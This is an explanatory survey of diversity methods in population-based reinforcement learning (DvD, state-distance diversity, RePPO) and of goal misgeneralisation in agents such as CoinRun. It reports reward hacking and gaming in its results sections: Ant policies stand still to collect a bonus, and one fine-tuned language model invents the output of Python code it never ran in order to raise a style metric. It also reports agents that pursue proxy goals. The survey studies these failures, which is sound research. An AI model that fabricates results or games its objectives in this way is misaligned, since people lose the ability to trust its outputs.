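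*Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced DvD, short for "diversity via determinants", which compares actions. DvD describes each policy by the actions it takes at a sample of states, puts the similarities between these descriptions into a matrix K, and maximises

(1 − λ) Σᵢ J(θᵢ) + λ det K

For two policies with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k². In a larger population, it is zero whenever any two members behave identically, however different the others are. *Phasic Diversity Optimization for Population-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that DvD adjusts λ during training, favoring values that have led to higher reward.

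Actions can also be redundant. Suppose a corridor of nine cells leads to a fork. In the corridor, buttons 1 and 2 both move the agent forward. At the fork, button 1 leads to a red circle and button 2 to a blue square.

| Policy | Button in the corridor | Button at the fork | Reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | Red circle |
| Q | 2 | 1 | Red circle |
| R | 1 | 2 | Blue square |

P and Q press different buttons in nine of the ten cells but follow the same path to the same object. P and R differ in only one cell and end up at different objects. A distance that averages over cells would be much larger between P and Q than between P and R, so P and Q would count as the more diverse pair.

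*Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in a football simulator. An idle player far from the ball can take random actions, which raises the action-based distance without changing the team's attack. Policies that people can't tell apart can therefore get high diversity scores.

Fu and colleagues also drew paths across a five-by-five grid, from the top left to the bottom right. Two run along the diagonal and a third follows the edge. By one action-based measure, the two diagonal paths are 2.65 apart, while the first diagonal path and the edge path are only 1 apart. Measuring the distance between the visited cells instead gives 2.83 and 4.90, which matches what people see. Checking only whether two policies visit the same cells isn't enough, because a path that shares no cell with two others counts as equally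 far from both, even if one runs right beside it.

Their own measure is

D(π, π′) = E[ g(d(s, s′)) ]

where s and s′ are states visited by the two policies, d is the distance between those states and g is an increasing function. They train one policy at a time and give it extra reward for visiting states far from those of earlier policies. They proved that this can match the total reward of a population trained jointly if one accepts half the minimum distance between members.

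In three football scenarios, Fu and colleagues trained sets of four policies and counted the distinct ball-passing routes in each set. Sets that differed only in random seed had between 1.7 and 2.7 routes on average. A method that pushes actions apart produced 1.6 to 2.0, and was worse than changing the seed in two of the three scenarios. The better version of the state-based method produced 3.0 in every scenario. DvD matched it in the simplest scenario but ran out of memory in the other two.

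State distance depends on which parts of the state it includes. If the idle player wandered about instead of standing still, its changing position would raise the distance even though the attack stayed the same. Fu and colleagues also assume direct access to the positions of objects. With only pixels, a program would first have to learn what the objects are.

### Repelling behaviour descriptors

A *behaviour descriptor* is a short vector of designer-chosen measurements of what a policy does. For a walking robot, it might be the share of time each foot spends on the ground. *Quality-diversity* optimisation uses descriptors to look for policies that are both good and different from one another. Its usual methods divide the space of descriptors into cells and store the best policy found in each cell, which takes a lot of computing resources when every policy is a large network.

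Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a small population instead. Their method, *Repulsive Population Policy Optimization* (RePPO), starts from an objective that two of them had developed earlier:

S = Σᵢ fᵢ − Σᵢ<ⱼ √(fᵢfⱼ) · exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖²/ℓ²)

Here fᵢ is the quality of policy i (its return), bᵢ is its descriptor, and ℓ sets the range of the repulsion. Two policies of quality 1 with the same descriptor score 2 − 1 = 1, so the second adds nothing. If their descriptors are far apart, they score 2. The penalty for overlap is smaller when one policy is poor. For two policies with the same descriptor and qualities 1 and 0.01, it is only 0.1.

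Increasing S by gradient ascent requires the gradient of a policy's descriptor with respect to its weights. The descriptor depends on the states the policy visits, and we can't differentiate through an environment such as an arcade game. RePPO avoids this problem by using descriptors that add up over time. At each step the environment gives a vector of signals m, such as +1 if the left foot is down and −1 if it's up, and the descriptor b is the expected sum of these vectors. Return is the expected sum of rewards, and reinforcement learning already has methods for increasing such sums from sampled experience. Moving b in a direction v is therefore the same as training the policy on the reward v · m.

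Differentiating S then gives each policy k its own reward:

r̃ₖ = Wₖ r + cₖ · m

where r is the ordinary task reward and

cₖ = Σᵢ≠ₖ (2√(fₖfᵢ)/ℓ²) · exp(−‖bₖ − bᵢ‖²/ℓ²) · (bₖ − bᵢ)

The vector cₖ points away from the other policies, most strongly from good ones nearby. Like the kernel force described at the start, it vanishes when two policies coincide and fades when they are far apart. Suppose two robots of quality 1 have left-foot descriptors of 0.2 and 0, and ℓ² is 0.1. Then c is 2.68 for the first robot, which gets a bonus for every step with its left foot down, and −2.68 for the second, which gets a bonus for every step with its left foot up. RePPO recomputes these bonuses after each round of experience.

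### Why the task reward keeps a weight of one

The other coefficient in the formula caused trouble:

Wₖ = 1 − ½ Σᵢ≠ₖ √(fᵢ/fₖ) · exp(−‖bₖ − bᵢ‖²/ℓ²)

Four equally good policies with the same descriptor each have a weight of 1 − 3/2 = −0.5. For 32 such policies, each weight is −14.5. When the weight is negative, training rewards a policy for performing worse, because a worse policy gets a smaller penalty for overlapping with the others. Negative weights are likely early in training, before the policies have spread out.

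The formula also makes it hard for a policy to recover. If a policy's quality is less than a quarter of that of another policy with the same descriptor, that neighbour alone makes its weight negative. As the policy gets worse, fₖ shrinks and the weight becomes more negative.

Hedayatian and colleagues tried the exact weight on a simulated humanoid, and training collapsed with all three random seeds. The best policy's return averaged 282, compared with 8,336 when they fixed the weight at one. Policies learned behaviours such as falling over immediately and never recovered. RePPO therefore always uses a weight of one. Its updates no longer follow the gradient of S exactly, but every policy is always trained to improve at the task.

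RePPO optimizes the combined reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much a policy changes at each update. It separately estimates an action's benefit for the task and for each behaviour signal, then puts these estimates on a common scale before adding them. It also caps the total strength of the repulsion and, in most experiments, counts only the eight nearest neighbours.

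On the humanoid, raising the cap from 0.1 to 1 increased the effective number of distinct behaviours from 3.9 to 6.3, with little change in average return. Raising it further, to 8, added almost no diversity, and average return fell from 6,200 to 4,691.

### Robots and arcade games

Hedayatian and colleagues compared RePPO with a plain ensemble trained with the same code but without the repulsion. In the robot tasks, each population had 32 policies and 2.05 billion steps of experience in total. In the Atari games, each population had eight policies that learned from the screen, with 10 million steps per policy. Each figure below is an average over five random seeds, with the plain ensemble's result before the arrow and RePPO's after it.

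The last column is the *Vendi Score*, which estimates the effective number of distinct behaviours from the descriptors. It is 1 if all the policies have the same descriptor and equals the number of policies if their descriptors are all far apart. For the robots, the mean return and the Vendi Score exclude policies whose return was less than 10% of the best found on the task, or 25% on Ant.

| Task | Descriptor | Mean return | Best return | Vendi Score |
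|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Ground contact of four feet | 3,683 → 3,011 | 4,339 → 4,090 | 1.10 → 1.82 |
| HalfCheetah | Ground contact of two feet | 9,125 → 4,419 | 10,185 → 9,536 | 1.04 → 6.02 |
| Humanoid | Ground contact of two feet | 6,744 → 6,130 | 8,601 → 8,190 | 1.28 → 6.38 |
| Walker2D | Ground contact of two feet | 6,191 → 4,035 | 7,624 → 7,764 | 1.15 → 4.59 |
| Boxing | Distance to opponent, height in ring | 93 → 91 | 96 → 98 | 1.72 → 2.96 |
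| Asterix | Horizontal position, lane | 2,945 → 2,939 | 3,352 → 3,426 | 2.46 → 4.01 |
| Seaquest | Horizontal position, depth | 1,469 → 1,855 | 1,907 → 3,382 | 1.50 → 4.33 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Order of clearing the maze's halves | 2,215 → 2,088 | 2,730 → 2,588 | 2.30 → 3.38 |

The robot policies trained without RePPO nearly all settled on the same gait, and RePPO made the policies more varied in every task. With RePPO, the average return on HalfCheetah fell by half, but the best policy's return fell by only about 6%. In the games, the added diversity barely reduced returns.

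RePPO also did well against methods that store policies in cells. DCRL-ME, the strongest of these on most robot tasks, had a higher Vendi Score than RePPO on Ant (2.69) and Walker2D (5.21), but its best policy on Ant earned only 1,335. Many of the policies stored for Ant stood nearly still with different legs in the air and collected a bonus for not falling over. The stricter cut-off on Ant was meant to exclude them. In the games, RePPO was compared with RefQD, whose thousand stored policies share most of one network. RefQD had far lower game scores in every game. The paper describes RePPO as more diverse than RefQD in every game, but its results show RefQD as slightly more diverse on Ms. Pac-Man (3.65 against 3.38).

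Hedayatian and colleagues summarise each population by multiplying its mean return by its Vendi Score, and RePPO had the highest product in all eight tasks. This measure gives diversity generous weight. On HalfCheetah, the plain ensemble earned twice RePPO's mean return but only about a third of its combined score. The Vendi Score also uses the same descriptors that training pushes apart, so a high value confirms that the repulsion worked but doesn't show that the policies differ in any other way.

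Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine, gives better evidence because training with repulsion produced a strategy that independent training had missed. The independently trained policies all patrolled near the sea floor. In four of the five RePPO populations, the best policy stayed just below the surface and outscored every independently trained policy.

### Language models with different styles

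Hedayatian and colleagues also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Granite-4.1-3B, to solve competition mathematics problems. The five members of each population shared a frozen model and differed in their low-rank adapters. The task reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

Four descriptors measured how a solution was written: the share of Python code, how often the model wrote that it was checking its work, the share of mathematical notation, and the share of lists and headings. Incorrect solutions scored zero on all four. Without that rule, a member could have moved away from the others by writing wrong answers in an unusual style.

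In the table below, accuracy is for a single attempt at each test problem. The last column shows how often a simple classifier correctly identified which member wrote a solution from the words in it. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | Population | Accuracy | Vendi Score | Author identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Plain ensemble | 42.3% | 1.04 | 41% |
| Qwen3 | RePPO | 41.3% | 1.85 | 82% |
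| Granite | Plain ensemble | 56.0% | 1.03 | 53% |
| Granite | RePPO | 55.0% | 2.57 | 81% |

The members acquired recognisable styles and lost about one point of accuracy. Prompting the original models for different styles worked much worse. The Vendi Score stayed below 1.12, and accuracy was lower than with no style instruction.

The new styles didn't help the populations solve more problems. With eight attempts per member, 40 in total, the RePPO populations solved 71.5% of the problems with Qwen3 and 79.1% with Granite, while the plain ensembles solved 71.3% and 79.3%. Hedayatian and colleagues looked at solutions to a problem about seating two boys next to each other in a row of eight children. Every member treated the boys as a single block and arranged seven items. They concede that the differences were "mostly in presentation rather than in strategy".

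Some of the styles were superficial. One Qwen3 member put Python code in 92% of its solutions, almost always after it had already solved the problem in prose. It couldn't run the code, so it made up the output, which was correct only about half the time. One Granite member sometimes repeated the same check several times. Both habits raised the descriptors as they were defined.

### Different means, different goals

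RePPO gives every member the same task reward, and its descriptors measure how members earn it. A humanoid that walks forward and one that hops forward have very different foot contacts, but the goal of both is to move forward. Likewise, a mathematics model that writes in lists has the same goal as one that writes in paragraphs. In Seaquest, keeping the submarine shallow and keeping it deep are two ways of scoring points.

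RePPO's members may have different goals, because each trains on its own mixture of task reward and behaviour bonus. A robot with a bonus for keeping its left foot down, for example, may come to value that for its own sake. But this difference comes from the bonuses the designer added, not from different interpretations of the task reward that the training data left open. A member that gives up half its return to keep an unusual gait also no longer fits the task reward as well as the others do.

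The opposite case, in which agents with different goals behave alike throughout training, is more worrying. If every training maze contains one red circle and nothing else of interest, an agent that seeks red things and one that seeks circles can have the same actions, visited states and descriptors, so none of these distances would push them apart. A descriptor that counts red squares collected doesn't help either, because both agents collect none. Telling the agents apart requires a maze with a red square and a blue circle, where their goals lead to different moves.

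In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) state this condition precisely. They compare the true goal with a *proxy goal*, which usually leads to the same behaviour. A training level fails to distinguish the two if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, so training on it never penalises an agent for pursuing the proxy perfectly. For example, if the cheese in a maze is always in the top left corner, a mouse that goes to the corner does as well as one that goes to the cheese.

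### CoinRun with the coin moved

The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

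The result was consistent across random seeds, so the members of a plain ensemble would probably all have learned the wrong goal. A population with varied jumping styles might have done no better.

Moving the coin rules out "get the coin" as the agent's goal, but the goal could still be to move right or to reach the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to separate these two, and the results favoured moving right.

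A success rate alone can also mislead, because an agent heading for the end of a level will run into some coins by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) found that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while an agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The standard agent didn't seek out the coin and ran on past it after missing it, so the paper suggests that its small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

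In a second experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents earned reward for opening chests, and keys were only a means to that end. Each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, but the agents still routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. Pursuing keys and pursuing open chests had led to nearly the same behaviour in training because keys were scarce.

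A few situations where the goals lead to different behavior can be enough to correct the agent, provided it receives reward in them. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level taught the agent to find coins anywhere.

### Separating goals with a population

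Adding rewarded levels works only if someone knows which levels to add, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues automate the search. Ordinary training maximises average return, so it can overlook rare levels. If only 1% of training levels distinguish the two goals and returns lie between 0 and 1, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may well produce such an agent.

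Their alternative uses an adversary that searches for levels with high *regret*, where the agent's return falls furthest short of the best possible. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best return under any mixture of the available levels. In their grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust to goal misgeneralisation than training on randomly sampled levels, but still sometimes failed.

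This approach changes the levels and trains only one agent. It also needs a reliable reward for the true goal in the levels the adversary finds. A population would be most useful when that reward is missing, because its members can disagree about a level that nobody has scored.

Experiments that train a repulsive population of agents to separate such goals are hard to find, even in 2025 and 2026. The most relevant older result is in *CoinRun*. Its agent, called ACE like the later method of Daniels and colleagues, first trained on levels with the coin at the right end, then kept learning without reward information on levels with the coin elsewhere. The paper reports that the agent generalised to the correct goal, which suggests that unrewarded levels can serve the same purpose for agents as unlabelled pictures do for classifiers.

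Measuring goals in a whole population of agents is feasible, at least in small mazes. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, some in two stages with a different object in each. They then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first, if either.

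Each object has a score for each agent, and the probability of choosing A over B is modelled as σ(score A − score B), the same formula used in reward models for comparisons. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects, so training had not forced their choices to be this consistent.

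A list of such scores would make a better descriptor for goals than foot contacts do. As with the reward distances in the previous section, one should first remove any constant added to all the scores, since it doesn't affect the choices. The main obstacle is that the full test takes 27,600 episodes per agent, so a training algorithm could use only a small sample of pairs at each step.

The scores also show that an agent's goal is hard to guess from its training. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. But an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour. Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training survived the second. Training members on different objects first might therefore be another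 way to give them different goals, without any repulsion.

To use repulsion, one could train every member on rewarded levels with the coin at the end and compare members on unrewarded levels with the coin elsewhere. Fu and colleagues' state distance would then favour a pair in which one member goes to the coin and the other to the end of the level, and nobody would have to name coins as the relevant feature. But it would also favour a member that jumps into a pit, because no reward on those levels discourages it. RePPO avoided the equivalent problem in mathematics by setting the descriptors of wrong answers to zero, which requires knowing the right answers. In CoinRun, one could count only episodes in which the agent survives and reaches either the coin or the end, so that incompetence isn't counted as a different goal, but the designer would have to list in advance the places an agent might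 learn to go.
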